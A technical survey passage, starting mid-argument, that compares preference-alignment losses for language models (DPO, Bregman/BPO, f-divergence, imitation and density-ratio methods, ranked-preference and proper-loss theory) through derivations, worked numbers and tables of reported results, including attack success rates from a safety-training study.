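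That step is not valid, because the probabilities of the two possible outcomes must sum to one in a likelihood. Here the other outcome would have probability (1 − M)^M, and at M = 0.5 the two probabilities add up to 1.41. For p = 0.8, the paper's condition gives M ≈ 0.58, but minimizing the average loss directly gives M ≈ 0.69. At p = 0.5, the minimum is at M = 0.5, as it should be, which contradicts the paper's condition.

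The conclusion still holds, because the shortened loss has its minimum at 0.69 rather than 0.8. It also holds with the omitted term restored, since the complete loss of Han and colleagues, with ε = 0.001, has its minimum at about 0.92 and so overstates the preference instead of understating it.

| Pairwise loss | Predicted preference at the minimum when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| DPO and every BPO loss | 0.80 |
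| f-DPO, through its own margin | 0.80 |
| Jeffrey divergence, shortened loss | 0.69 |
| Jeffrey divergence, full loss, ε = 0.001 | 0.92 |
| EXO, ε = 0.001 | 0.98 |

On ordinary preference pairs, BPO keeps DPO's target, but pairwise f-PO and EXO generally do not. An experiment that compares them on such data therefore compares different targets as well as different losses. If EXO performs better, the reason may be that it concentrates probability on the target's main peaks, or that it makes margins larger than the annotators' odds justify.

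## Learning the distribution of preferred responses

BPO, f-DPO and EXO all start from a model of how people compare two responses. One can instead look only at the preferred responses, treat them as a sample from some distribution, and train a policy to match that distribution. This target exists whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, because defining it requires no assumption about how annotators chose.

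From here on, p_good(y | x) is the probability of a response among those that people preferred or labelled good, and p_bad(y | x) is its probability among those they rejected or labelled bad.

### Preferred responses as demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of expert behaviour, without a reward to maximize. Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest case, and on preferred responses it minimizes KL(p_good ‖ π). *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces direct imitation learning (DIL), which aims to minimize KL(π ‖ p_good) instead, to concentrate the policy on the main peaks of its target, as EXO does.

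Nobody can evaluate p_good, so Xiao and colleagues add and subtract log π_ref:

−KL(π ‖ p_good) = E_π[log(p_good / π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and log(p_good / π_ref) as the reward. Its optimum is π_ref times the exponential of the reward, which is p_good. The partition function is the sum of p_good over all responses, so it equals 1. Unlike DPO, DIL doesn't need to cancel the partition function, so its loss can treat each response separately.

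The ratio to estimate is p_good / π_ref, and the policy models it as u = π / π_ref. In the table, u_w is the value of u for the preferred response and u_l is its value for the rejected one.

| Generator | DIL loss for one pair | Weight on raising log π(y_w) | Weight on lowering log π(y_l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | ½ u_l² − u_w | u_w | u_l² |
| KLIEP, without the constraint | u_l − log u_w | 1 | u_l |
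| Logistic regression | log(1 + u_l) + log(1 + 1/u_w) | 1 / (1 + u_w) | u_l / (1 + u_l) |

The weights come from *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). DPO gives both responses the same weight, which depends on the margin between them, whereas in DIL each response's weight depends on that response alone. LSIF, the default in DIL's experiments, gives the least weight to the preferred responses whose probabilities are lowest relative to the reference. If the policy gives a preferred response a tenth of its reference probability, LSIF pushes that response up a tenth as hard as it did at the start of training.

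### Rejected responses in place of reference samples

The denominator of DIL's ratio is the reference policy, so the loss requires responses sampled from that policy. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses instead. They consider this acceptable because they want rejected responses to become less likely. They report that the substitution works well, but it also changes what the loss estimates.

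When the KLIEP loss uses genuine reference samples, the average of u over them is the sum of π_ref · π / π_ref, which is 1 for every policy. Only the −log u_w term still depends on the policy, so training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. Any gain from this version of DIL over fine-tuning must therefore come from the rejected responses.

The same calculation shows that minimizing the KLIEP loss also minimizes KL(p_good ‖ π), the divergence that DIL was supposed to replace. No Bregman generator yields KL(π ‖ p_good), because that divergence contains π times the logarithm of the true ratio, while a Bregman loss contains the true ratio only in a linear term and a constant.

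When the rejected responses are the denominator sample, the losses estimate p_good / p_bad. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. Each comparison draws two responses independently from this policy, and annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time. A quarter of the comparisons pair A with itself and half pair A with B, so A makes up 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 65% of the preferred responses and 35% of the rejected ones. The estimated ratios should be 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 for A and 0.54 for B. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.93 and 0.27, which sum to 1.20. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the policy that minimizes each loss can only approximate these values.

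| DIL loss | Probability of A at the minimum |
|---|---|
| LSIF | 0.80 |
| KLIEP | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 |
| Distribution of preferred responses | 0.65 |

All three overshoot the distribution they are meant to imitate, but by different amounts. In BPO, the target policy is the same for every generator, but in DIL as originally trained, it depends partly on the generator.

The datasets also depart from the theory. For dialogue and summarization, Xiao and colleagues made the reference policy by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses. If that fine-tuning had worked perfectly, p_good / π_ref would be 1 everywhere, leaving nothing to imitate. Their other experiments used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each from a range of other models. GPT-4 scored the responses. The preferred response is the highest-scoring one, and the rejected one is a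 random pick from the other three, so neither is a sample from the reference policy.

They also replaced each response's log-probability under the policy with its per-token average, as SimPO does, to avoid length bias. Averaging also keeps the ratios in a manageable range. However, the exponentiated averages don't sum to one over all responses, so the argument that eliminated the partition function no longer applies.

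### Is RLHF a form of imitation?

Xiao and colleagues argue more broadly that RLHF is imitation learning. They start with a policy of the form π_ref · exp(r) / Z and fit it to the preferred responses by minimizing KL(p_good ‖ π). For each preferred response, the loss is −r(x, y_w) + log Z(x), where Z(x) sums π_ref · exp(r) over all responses. Replacing the reference policy in that sum with a uniform distribution over the two responses in the pair gives −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), the Bradley–Terry loss that trains RLHF's reward model, plus a constant. The reinforcement-learning stage then transfers the result to a policy that can generate text directly.

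The algebra is right, but the coin toss is a poor substitute for the reference policy because it always includes the response that won and changes with every record. In the example with A and B, fitting with the true reference policy gives A a probability of 65%, while the Bradley–Terry loss, which has the same form, gives 80%.

The paper derives DPO in a similar way from contrastive predictive coding, a method that trains a model to tell apart two samples, one from each of two distributions. The samples would come from p_good and π_ref. The best possible score for a response is log(p_good / π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting β log(π / π_ref) for the score gives the DPO loss. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref · (p_good / π_ref)^(1/β), which equals p_good only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, DPO would raise the ratio to the tenth power. The derivation also requires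 the rejected response to be an independent draw from the reference policy, which isn't true of a response chosen because it lost a comparison.

### A reference policy made of good and bad responses

Direct density-ratio optimization (DDRO), the method of Higuchi and Suzuki, uses good and bad responses from the start and connects them to the reference policy by an explicit assumption:

π_ref(y | x) = t · p_good(y | x) + (1 − t) · p_bad(y | x), with 0 < t < 1.

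The assumption is that the reference policy generates responses, annotators label each one, and a share t of the labels is "good". This share has to be the same for every prompt, which is a strong requirement because a model might answer a simple factual question well 95% of the time and a hard mathematical one 5% of the time. The assumption also fails in the experiments because Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia and LLaMA models on UltraFeedback responses that other models had written.

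Dividing the mixture by p_good gives π_ref / p_good = t + (1 − t) · p_bad / p_good. Solving for the last ratio and putting the policy in place of p_good gives the model ratio

g = (π_ref / π − t) / (1 − t).

This g equals p_bad / p_good exactly when π = p_good. For instance, suppose t = 0.5 and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose also that A makes up 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones, which is consistent with the mixture. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 then has g = (0.5 / 0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.25 for A, which is the true ratio 0.2 / 0.8.

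Since p_good is the denominator, the Bregman loss is

E_good[h′(g)g − h(g)] − E_bad[h′(g)].

The two sets of responses can differ in size and come from different prompts. Higuchi and Suzuki used the logistic generator, which gives the loss E_good[log(1 + g)] + E_bad[log(1 + 1/g)].

At t = 0.5 this has a simple interpretation. Removing the policy's share from the reference policy leaves π_rest = 2π_ref − π, which is the policy's implied estimate of p_bad. Then g = π_rest / π, and apart from constants the loss is

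−E_good[log π] − E_bad[log π_rest].

DDRO fits the policy π to the good responses by maximum likelihood and the remainder, 2π_ref − π, to the bad ones. Higuchi and Suzuki see this as the main difference from DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which reduce the policy's probability on bad responses. But raising 2π_ref − π on a bad response means lowering π on it, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

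The strength of the push does differ. With u = π / π_ref as before, Chen and colleagues give DDRO's weights at t = 0.5 as 1 for a good response and u / (2 − u) for a bad one. The weight on a bad response is therefore about 0.05 at u = 0.1, 1 at u = 1, and 19 at u = 1.9.

As u approaches 2, this weight grows without limit, because g is positive only while

π(y | x) < π_ref(y | x) / t.

The limit follows from the mixture assumption because p_bad can't be negative, so p_good can't exceed π_ref / t. At t = 0.5, a good response is at most twice as likely under p_good as under the reference policy. But a language model can exceed this limit during training. For a 300-token response, raising each token's probability by about 0.23% doubles the probability of the whole response. The logistic loss is undefined beyond the limit, and its gradients become very large just before it, which is consistent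 with the spikes Higuchi and Suzuki saw in training.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

An estimate is statistically consistent if it converges to the quantity sought as the data grow. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is consistent for p_good, and they bound the error for a finite dataset. Write π̂ for the trained policy and a for the smallest probability that p_good gives to any response that can occur. The average over datasets of E_good[(π̂ − p_good)²] is at most

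[2(1 − t)² / (t² μ a²)] · [4L(C_good + C_bad) + D_min].

The constant μ is the smallest value of h″ over the range of g, and L limits how fast the terms of the loss can change. C_good and C_bad are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the class of models can fit random noise on samples of the given sizes. They usually shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. D_min is the smallest Bregman divergence that any policy in the class achieves, and is zero if the class contains p_good.

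For whole texts, the factor 1/a² makes this bound useless. A response of 100 tokens with a typical token probability of one half has probability 2^−100, or about 8 · 10^−31. If this were the smallest probability, 1/a² would be about 10^60. The error on the left cannot exceed 1, so the bound would become informative only after about 10^120 labelled responses. Real responses are often longer, and the least likely good one has a probability far below 2^−100.

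This factor turns out to be avoidable. The proof goes from an error in g to an error in π through the identity

g − p_bad / p_good = π_ref · (p_good − π) / [(1 − t) · π · p_good].

Higuchi and Suzuki bound the right-hand side from below by replacing π_ref with t · a. But the mixture assumption gives a larger lower bound on π_ref, t · p_good, which cancels the p_good in the denominator and removes a from the constant.

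That repair exposes another weakness, which is the measure of error. It squares differences between raw text probabilities, and these are tiny for almost any policy. If every good response has a probability of about 10^−30, a policy that gives each of them ten times too little has an error below 10^−60. A guarantee that the error is small then says very little. It helps to keep the factor 1/π in the identity, because the same steps then bound a relative error:

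E_good[(1 − p_good / π)²] ≤ [(1 − t) / t]² · (2/μ) · (Bregman divergence).

For the policy that is wrong by a factor of ten, the left-hand side is 81, so this inequality does distinguish good policies from bad ones. It shows that a small enough Bregman divergence implies a good fit.

It is still unclear how much data is needed to make the divergence small. The theorem measures complexity on raw probabilities, but the loss depends on π_ref / π, which changes extremely fast when π is tiny. L is then on the order of 1/π, so the numbers are astronomical again. One could measure complexity on the ratios instead, but the theorem gives no rate for that.

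It also assumes that g stays within a bounded interval for every policy in the class. With the logistic generator, h″(g) is 1 / (g(1 + g)), so μ is about one in a million if g can reach 1,000. At t = 0.5, g reaches 1,000 when a response's probability falls to 1/500 of its reference probability, which is a drop of about 2% per token over 300 tokens.

The theorem covers only the plain Bregman loss. Higuchi and Suzuki trained with a modified version, in which they applied log σ to each logistic term to suppress the gradient spikes. This change moves the minimum. In the example where A makes up 80% of the good responses, the plain loss is lowest when the policy gives A a probability of 0.8, and the modified loss is lowest at 1. Their full objective also has a KL penalty, but they left it out of the gradient for stability, so it had no effect on the updates.

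DDRO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but this does not necessarily let it capture the preferences that Higuchi and Suzuki prove the model cannot represent. Those preferences are cycles among three responses with the same odds at each step. If the reference policy generates the three equally often, each wins half of its comparisons. Splitting the pairs into good and bad responses then makes p_good and p_bad identical, so DDRO's target is the reference policy. Bradley–Terry training gives the same result because it assigns the responses equal rewards. DDRO is consistent here because it estimates a different quantity, which does not reflect the cycle.

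### Alignment losses as measures of separation

At its minimum, a density-ratio loss equals an f-divergence, up to sign. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of alignment on this divergence. According to the paper, training estimates how far apart the good and bad responses are, and a model that has learned the difference also separates safe prompts from harmful ones in its internal representations.

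The theory starts from a formula for f-divergences as a maximum over scoring functions T:

D_f(p_good ‖ p_bad) = max over T of E_good[T] − E_bad[f*(T)],

where f*(s) is the largest value of su − f(u) over u. The best T is f′(ρ), with ρ = p_good / p_bad. An alignment loss results when T is an increasing function of the policy's implicit reward, r = β log(π / π_ref).

| Method | Loss | Divergence | Optimal policy |
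|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | E_good[σ(c − r)] + E_bad[σ(r − c)] | Total variation | Drops responses with ρ < 1 |
| Binary classifier optimization (BCO) | −E_good[log σ(r − c)] − E_bad[log σ(c − r)] | Jensen–Shannon | π_ref · ρ^(1/β) / Z |
| KL divergence optimizer (KLDO) | −E_good[r] + log E_bad[exp(r)] | KL(p_good ‖ p_bad) | π_ref · ρ^(1/β) / Z |

BCO is an earlier method for unpaired labels, and this paper introduces KLDO. KTO and BCO define the offset c differently, but in both it is an average recomputed during training. Haldar and colleagues also define a general version for any f-divergence.

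Some of these losses have appeared under other names. BCO with β = 1 and c = 0 is DIL's logistic loss with rejected responses in the denominator, and KLDO differs from DIL's KLIEP loss mainly by a logarithm. DIL describes its ratio as preferred over reference, but "preferred over rejected" better describes what the code computes.

DPO fits the theory less well. Haldar and colleagues prove only that its lowest loss is at least a negative multiple of the total variation distance. The DPO loss is never negative, so this bound holds for any two distributions and gives no information about DPO.

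The equalities for the other methods hold exactly only if r can take any value, but r is restricted because a policy's probabilities must sum to one for every prompt. For BCO and KLDO, the optimal r is log ρ plus one constant for the whole dataset. A policy can achieve this only if the sum of π_ref · ρ^(1/β) over responses is the same for every prompt. With β = 1 and two equally likely responses whose ratios are 4 and 1/4, the sum is 2.125. For a prompt where good and bad responses have the same distribution, the sum is 1. The two prompts need different constants, so in general the loss doesn't reach the stated divergence. DDRO avoids this because under its mixture assumption the optimal policy already sums to one.

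Haldar and colleagues call a method "alignment consistent" if its optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by a nondecreasing, nonconstant function of ρ. This condition is mild and does not concern convergence with more data. DDRO also meets it, since its target is π_ref · ρ / (tρ + 1 − t).

They favour KLDO because KL divergence keeps growing as two distributions move apart, even after other divergences have levelled off. They illustrate this with pairs of normal distributions at increasing distances, where the quantity that DPO estimates levels off first. But the value of the divergence is a by-product. KLDO and BCO have the same optimal policy by the paper's theorem, so the choice between them can matter only through what happens before training reaches the optimum.

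### Safety experiments

To test the theory, Haldar and colleagues built a dataset in which good and bad responses differ as much as possible. For a safe prompt, the good response is a helpful answer and the bad one is a fixed refusal sentence. For a harmful prompt, the refusal is the good response and a harmful answer is the bad one. The researchers trained five models on this dataset and measured how often harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded.

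| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 13.3% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 40.4% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Attacks succeeded most often with DPO on four of the five models, which fits the claim that DPO separates good from bad less sharply. The case for KLDO in particular is weaker, because attacks succeeded less often with BCO than with KLDO on three models, and on Llama 3.2 1B they succeeded less often even with DPO.

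KLDO looks stronger on general helpfulness, which GPT-4o judged by comparing each model's answers with those of its KLDO counterpart. On Gemma 2 2B, the other methods won only 11% to 19% of the comparisons. On Qwen, KTO and BCO were level with KLDO or slightly ahead. On Mistral, DPO won 60%, though the DPO-trained Mistral also complied with most of the harmful requests.

The theory also predicts that models that separate safe and harmful prompts more clearly will resist attacks better. The correlation between attack success and the distance between the two groups of prompts was −0.44 (p = 0.027). This is modest support, since the distance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in attack success and the data combine five base models. A second measure, how tightly the prompts cluster, did not correlate significantly with attack success.

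Changing the training data had a large effect. Haldar and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on ordinary preference data, where both responses to a safe prompt are helpful but one is better. Compared with that data, the refusal dataset reduced attack success with every loss, by 30% for DPO and by 51% to 59% for the others. With KTO, for example, it fell from 32% to 13%. They ran this comparison on only one small model.

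*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the approach from fixed datasets to reinforcement learning, where the policy generates a group of responses and those with above-average reward count as good. The resulting method outperformed standard GRPO on mathematical reasoning. The paper tests models of up to 7 billion parameters and does not claim that any one divergence is best.

### From pairs to rankings

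An annotator who ranks five responses gives more information than one who picks the better of two. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by assuming that people choose the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) instead turn a ranking into a good and a bad distribution, a method they call f-RPO.

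Given a ranking of k responses, their construction picks a rank i with probability proportional to k − i and treats the response at that rank as good. It then picks a worse rank j > i with probability proportional to j − i and treats that response as bad. With three responses, the good distribution puts 2/3 of its weight on the top response and 1/3 on the middle one, while the bad distribution puts 2/9 on the middle response and 7/9 on the last. With two responses, the method reduces to the pairwise theory.

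The ratio ρ = p_good / p_bad then depends only on how a response compares with others that the same source might have produced. For three responses, if F is the share of possible responses that are worse,

ρ = 6F / [(1 − F)(7 − 3F)].

The ratio is 12.6 for a response better than 90% of the alternatives, 1.1 for a median response, and 0.1 for a response better than only 10%. Haldar and colleagues prove that with these weights a better response never has a lower ratio, and so never has a lower implicit reward at the optimum.

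The proof assumes that every response has a fixed utility and that the response with the higher utility always ranks higher, so annotators never disagree and preferences never form cycles. This assumption is itself a model of comparisons, which the approach was meant to avoid, and it is stricter than Bradley–Terry in one respect.

Ordering the rewards correctly doesn't guarantee that the policy orders the responses correctly, because the reference policy may strongly favour a worse response. The theorem therefore requires a small enough β. Suppose ρ is four times higher for the better response, and the reference policy makes the worse one a million times more likely. With a KL divergence, β must be at most log 4 / log 10^6, or about 0.1. The condition must hold for all adjacent pairs, including near ties, where the permitted β approaches zero. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings with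 clear gaps between neighbours in their experiments.

The experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback. Different models generated five responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. To test a trained policy, fixed responses were ranked by the average log-probability per token that the policy gave them, and this ranking was compared with the target ranking using Spearman correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). The table gives the averages over five runs for Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

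| Training method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| f-RPO, KL(p_bad ‖ p_good) | 0.165 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 |
| DPO with the Plackett–Luce model | 0.113 |
| f-RPO, Pearson chi-squared | 0.105 |
| f-RPO, Jensen–Shannon | 0.104 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| f-RPO, squared Hellinger | 0.094 |
| f-RPO, KL(p_good ‖ p_bad) | 0.093 |
| No preference training | 0.031 |

These correlations are all low, but the differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Using rankings instead of pairs raised DPO's score by about 0.014. Switching from Plackett–Luce DPO to the best f-RPO loss added another 0.05, but four of the six divergences did worse than Plackett–Luce DPO.

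GPT-4.1 mini also judged answers from the two leading variants to be better. On Qwen 1.5B, the total-variation version beat the untrained base model in 81% of comparisons, while Plackett–Luce DPO beat it in 57%. On Llama 8B, the win rates were much closer, at 55% and 49%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that a divergence should respond strongly to large separations. KL(p_good ‖ p_bad), the choice behind KLDO, came last among the trained models, and total variation, which levels off early, came second. The optimal policy doesn't explain the order either. The two KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence all lead to the same optimum, π_ref · ρ^(1/β) / Z, yet their scores range from 0.093 to 0.165. The optimum for total variation depends only on whether ρ is above or below 1, so it doesn't distinguish the best response from the second best if both have ratios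 above 1. Total variation's high score must come from how the loss behaves during training, which the theory of optimal policies doesn't describe.

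## What a Bregman loss adds to a loss on the reward margin

On paired data, the ratio R that BPO estimates depends only on the reward margin m, since R = exp(−m). Every BPO loss is therefore a margin loss, a function φ(m) that depends on a preference pair only through m. For example, the KLIEP loss R + log R equals exp(−m) − m. Researchers had already tried several margin losses borrowed from classification before BPO appeared. One could therefore see BPO as only adding more margin losses and giving them a new derivation.

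The Bregman losses are the subset of margin losses that keep DPO's target policy.

### Preference learning as classification

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats predicting which response in a preference pair won as a classification problem. The reward margin m is the classifier's score, and the prediction is right when m is positive. Counting wrong predictions gives a step function, which gradient descent can't minimize, so classification methods use smoother losses. Any of these losses, applied to m, can train a policy. The resulting framework, GPO, includes DPO, which uses the logistic loss, and two other existing methods.

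In simplified form, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, max(0, 1 − m), which has no gradient once the margin reaches 1. *RePO* (2025) describes the original as a required gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, plus a regularization term. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss (m − 1)², which also penalizes margins above 1. GPO adds losses that had no counterpart in preference learning, such as the exponential loss exp(−m), from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, and the Savage loss 1 / (1 + exp(m))².

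Tang and colleagues prove that the best policy under any of these losses is the RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimizes the same loss, so the choice of loss determines which reward the policy optimizes. They also require φ to slope downwards at m = 0. For a convex loss, this makes the best margin positive when most annotators prefer the response and negative when most reject it, but it does not determine how large the margin should be.

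### A test for Bregman losses

Kim and colleagues do not say which margin losses belong to their family, but a condition is easy to derive. Suppose annotators prefer response a to response b with probability p, and let m be a's margin over b. If b wins, the margin is −m, so the average loss is pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(−m), and its slope is pφ′(m) − (1 − p)φ′(−m). DPO's target requires exp(m) = p / (1 − p). The slope is zero at that margin, whatever the value of p, if and only if

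φ′(−m) = exp(m) φ′(m) for every m.

Every BPO loss passes this test, because for every generator the reversed comparison exerts 1/R = exp(m) times as much force.

The converse holds too. Take any smooth, strictly decreasing φ that passes the test, and choose a generator with

h″(R) = −φ′(−log R) / (2R²).

This is positive, so h is strictly convex. The terms with h″(R) and h″(1/R) in the BPO gradient each contribute half of φ′(m), so BPO with this generator recovers φ up to a constant. For the logistic loss, the formula gives h″(R) = 1 / (2R(1 + R)), which is the second derivative of half the logistic generator, as expected.

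The test is easier to interpret after comparing each loss with DPO, whose force on a margin is σ(−m). Write the force of another loss as

−φ′(m) = w(m) · σ(−m).

Substituting this into the test gives w(−m) = w(m), so a smooth, decreasing margin loss is a Bregman loss exactly when its weight relative to DPO is an even function. The weight can depend on how confident the policy is about a pair, but not on whether it ranks the pair correctly.

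| Loss | Weight w(m) | Weight at 90% confidence, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | 1 / (2 cosh²(m/2)) | 0.36 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 1 | 1 |
| exp(−m/2) | cosh(m/2) | 1.67 |
| KLIEP | 2 + 2 cosh(m) | 2.78 |
| LSIF, with h = (R − 1)² | 4 cosh(m) + 4 cosh(2m) | 22.5 |

Here cosh(z) = (exp(z) + exp(−z)) / 2, which is 1 at z = 0 and grows exponentially in both directions. With s = 4, the weight of SBA is

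w(m) = cosh((λ + ½)m) · cosh(m/2).

This depends on λ only through its distance from −½, so replacing λ with −1 − λ leaves it unchanged. At λ = −½, the first factor is 1 and SBA is the exponential loss exp(−m/2). No value of λ gives DPO, because SBA's weight always grows with confidence.

### Why opposite generators give the same loss

The symmetry in λ is one case of a more general symmetry. A BPO loss uses each comparison twice, once as observed, with ratio R, and once with the responses swapped, with ratio 1/R, so the generators h(R) and R · h(1/R) give the same loss. The second generator is −log R for KLIEP and 1/R for LSIF, up to scale and linear terms that have no effect.

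The two generators in each of these pairs behave very differently in ordinary density-ratio estimation. LSIF and the generator 1/t are the same loss on preference pairs, but they give different estimates in the earlier three-outcome example. LSIF gave u = 3.04, close to the value of 3 that fits the large ratio, while 1/t gives u = 4.97, close to the value of 5 that fits the small one.

This limits how much we can infer about preference learning from the density-ratio literature. In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2024) points out that none of the usual losses favors accurate estimates of large ratios, although large ratios matter most in many applications, so he proposes generators whose h″ increases with the ratio. One of these generators was among the best methods in 56% of 484 model-selection tasks with text, sensor data and images, compared with 23% for a kernel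 version of LSIF and 13% for logistic regression. The average gains in accuracy over the better of those two methods were at most about one percentage point.

Paired preferences don't allow this choice, because a large ratio for one ordering of a pair is a small ratio for the other. Zellinger's best generator, with h″(R) = exp(2R), would also suit BPO poorly. Its gradient with respect to the reward margin would be about 800 times as large for a pair that the policy ranks correctly with 80% confidence as for a pair at the start of training.

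### Where the other margin losses lead

The hinge and squared losses fail the test, which requires the slopes at −m and m to differ by a factor of exp(m). The hinge loss has a slope of −1 at both points when m is between −1 and 1. The squared loss has slopes of −3 at −0.5 and −1 at 0.5, a ratio of 3 rather than the required exp(0.5), which is about 1.65.

The minima of these losses on the reward margin m come from minimizing the average loss pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(−m). The table shows the minima for the losses in GPO and what each implies for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, when annotators prefer one of them 80% of the time and β = 0.1.

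| GPO loss | Margin at the minimum | Margin for p = 0.8 | Probability of the less preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(p / (1 − p)) | 1.39 | 0.0001% |
| Savage | log(p / (1 − p)) | 1.39 | 0.0001% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 for every p between ½ and 1 | 1.00 | 0.005% |
| Exponential, exp(−m) | ½ log(p / (1 − p)) | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| Squared (IPO) | 2p − 1 | 0.60 | 0.25% |
| Truncated squared, max(0, 1 − m)² | 2p − 1 | 0.60 | 0.25% |

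The exponential loss misses DPO's target only because of its scale. The loss exp(−m) with a given β is the same function of the policy as exp(−m/2) with 2β, so it leads to DPO's target for 2β. GPO therefore already included SBA with λ = −½, the value Kim and colleagues used for their Llama benchmark model.

The hinge loss discards the strength of a preference. The reward margin that minimizes the expected loss is 1 whether annotators prefer a response 51% or 99% of the time.

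IPO also keeps this information, but its margin is linear in the preference probability. *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives IPO's original scaling, in which the best margin is p − ½, half the value in the table. When a dataset compares many responses, Tang and colleagues show that the squared loss leads to a reward based on the probability that a response beats a random alternative. This reward exists for any pattern of preferences, so IPO doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is also bounded, which keeps the policy from becoming deterministic even if annotators always agree.

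Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a small example from the paper that introduced IPO. It has three responses, a uniform reference policy and three comparisons, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Under DPO, the probability of A keeps rising towards 1, however large β is. With the squared loss and β = 1, exact calculation gives A, B and C probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%.

Like DPO, every Bregman loss keeps pushing up the margin of a comparison that appears in only one order. A developer who has one label per pair and wants training to stop at a finite margin has to use a loss outside the Bregman family or add a term to the loss.

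### Proper losses

The even-weight condition is an instance of the theory of proper losses, which dates back to the 1950s. A loss for predicted probabilities is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If weather forecasts are scored with a loss that isn't proper, forecasters can get a better score by exaggerating. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a general characterization of proper losses in 1971.

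Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, split a loss on a real-valued score into a proper loss and a link, which converts the score into a probability. They prove that a differentiable margin loss fits this scheme only with the link

probability = φ′(−m) / (φ′(−m) + φ′(m)).

Setting this probability equal to DPO's σ(m) and rearranging gives the test for Bregman losses. For the squared loss, the probability is (1 + m) / 2 for margins between −1 and 1, so IPO with a margin of 0.6 predicts an 80% preference, which is correct under IPO's own mapping from margins to probabilities. The hinge loss assigns 50% to every margin between −1 and 1, and Reid and Williamson conclude that it suits classification but not probability estimation.

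Kim and colleagues say that many variants of DPO, including SLiC and IPO, have a limited probabilistic interpretation and rest mainly on heuristics. This seems fair for SLiC, but IPO has a clear probabilistic interpretation, using a linear link where DPO uses a logistic one.

BPO keeps the logistic link and varies the proper loss. Reid and Williamson describe every proper loss by a weight function over probabilities c between 0 and 1. Multiplying this function by c(1 − c) gives w, the weight relative to DPO. The loss is symmetric between the two outcomes exactly when the weight function has the same value at c and 1 − c, which is the even-weight condition. Apart from smoothness requirements, the BPO family is the set of strictly proper, symmetric losses with a logistic link.

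Their 2009 table of examples includes several members of this family. The log loss is DPO, the boosting loss is twice SBA at λ = −½, and the square loss on probabilities is half the Savage loss. An unnamed row has the weight function 1 / (c²(1 − c)²), the same as KLIEP on pairs.

A 2016 result by Menon and Ong, which Zellinger restates, explains why ratios and probabilities lead to the same losses. For any strictly proper loss, the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum is a Bregman divergence between the true and predicted probabilities and also, up to a constant factor, a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated density ratios.

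We can check this for DPO at the start of training, when R = 1, on a pair where one response is preferred 80% of the time. Computed from probabilities, the excess loss is the KL divergence between an 80/20 split and a 50/50 split, which is 0.193. Computed from ratios, the Bregman divergence with half the logistic generator is 0.120 when the preferred response wins and 0.482 when the other response wins. The weighted average, 0.8 · 0.120 + 0.2 · 0.482, is also 0.193.

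### Can any loss fit any model of choice?

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that for any strictly monotone loss and any strictly monotone model of how people choose, some strictly proper loss connects the two. They infer that designers of preference losses can ignore the choice model.

The two results are compatible because a proper loss has two terms, one for when response a wins and one for when response b wins. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues matches only one term to the given loss and doesn't require the other to match. For example, with the exponential loss and the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is exp(−m) if a wins and m if b wins. If a wins with probability p, the expected loss is p exp(−m) + (1 − p)m, which is lowest when m equals the true log-odds.

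Ordinary training on preference pairs doesn't have this freedom. It uses the loss exp(−m) for whichever response won, so the loss when b wins is exp(m), and the minimum moves to half the log-odds. Applying the missing part of the loss to each comparison with the responses swapped restores it and gives exp(−m) − m, which is BPO's KLIEP loss.

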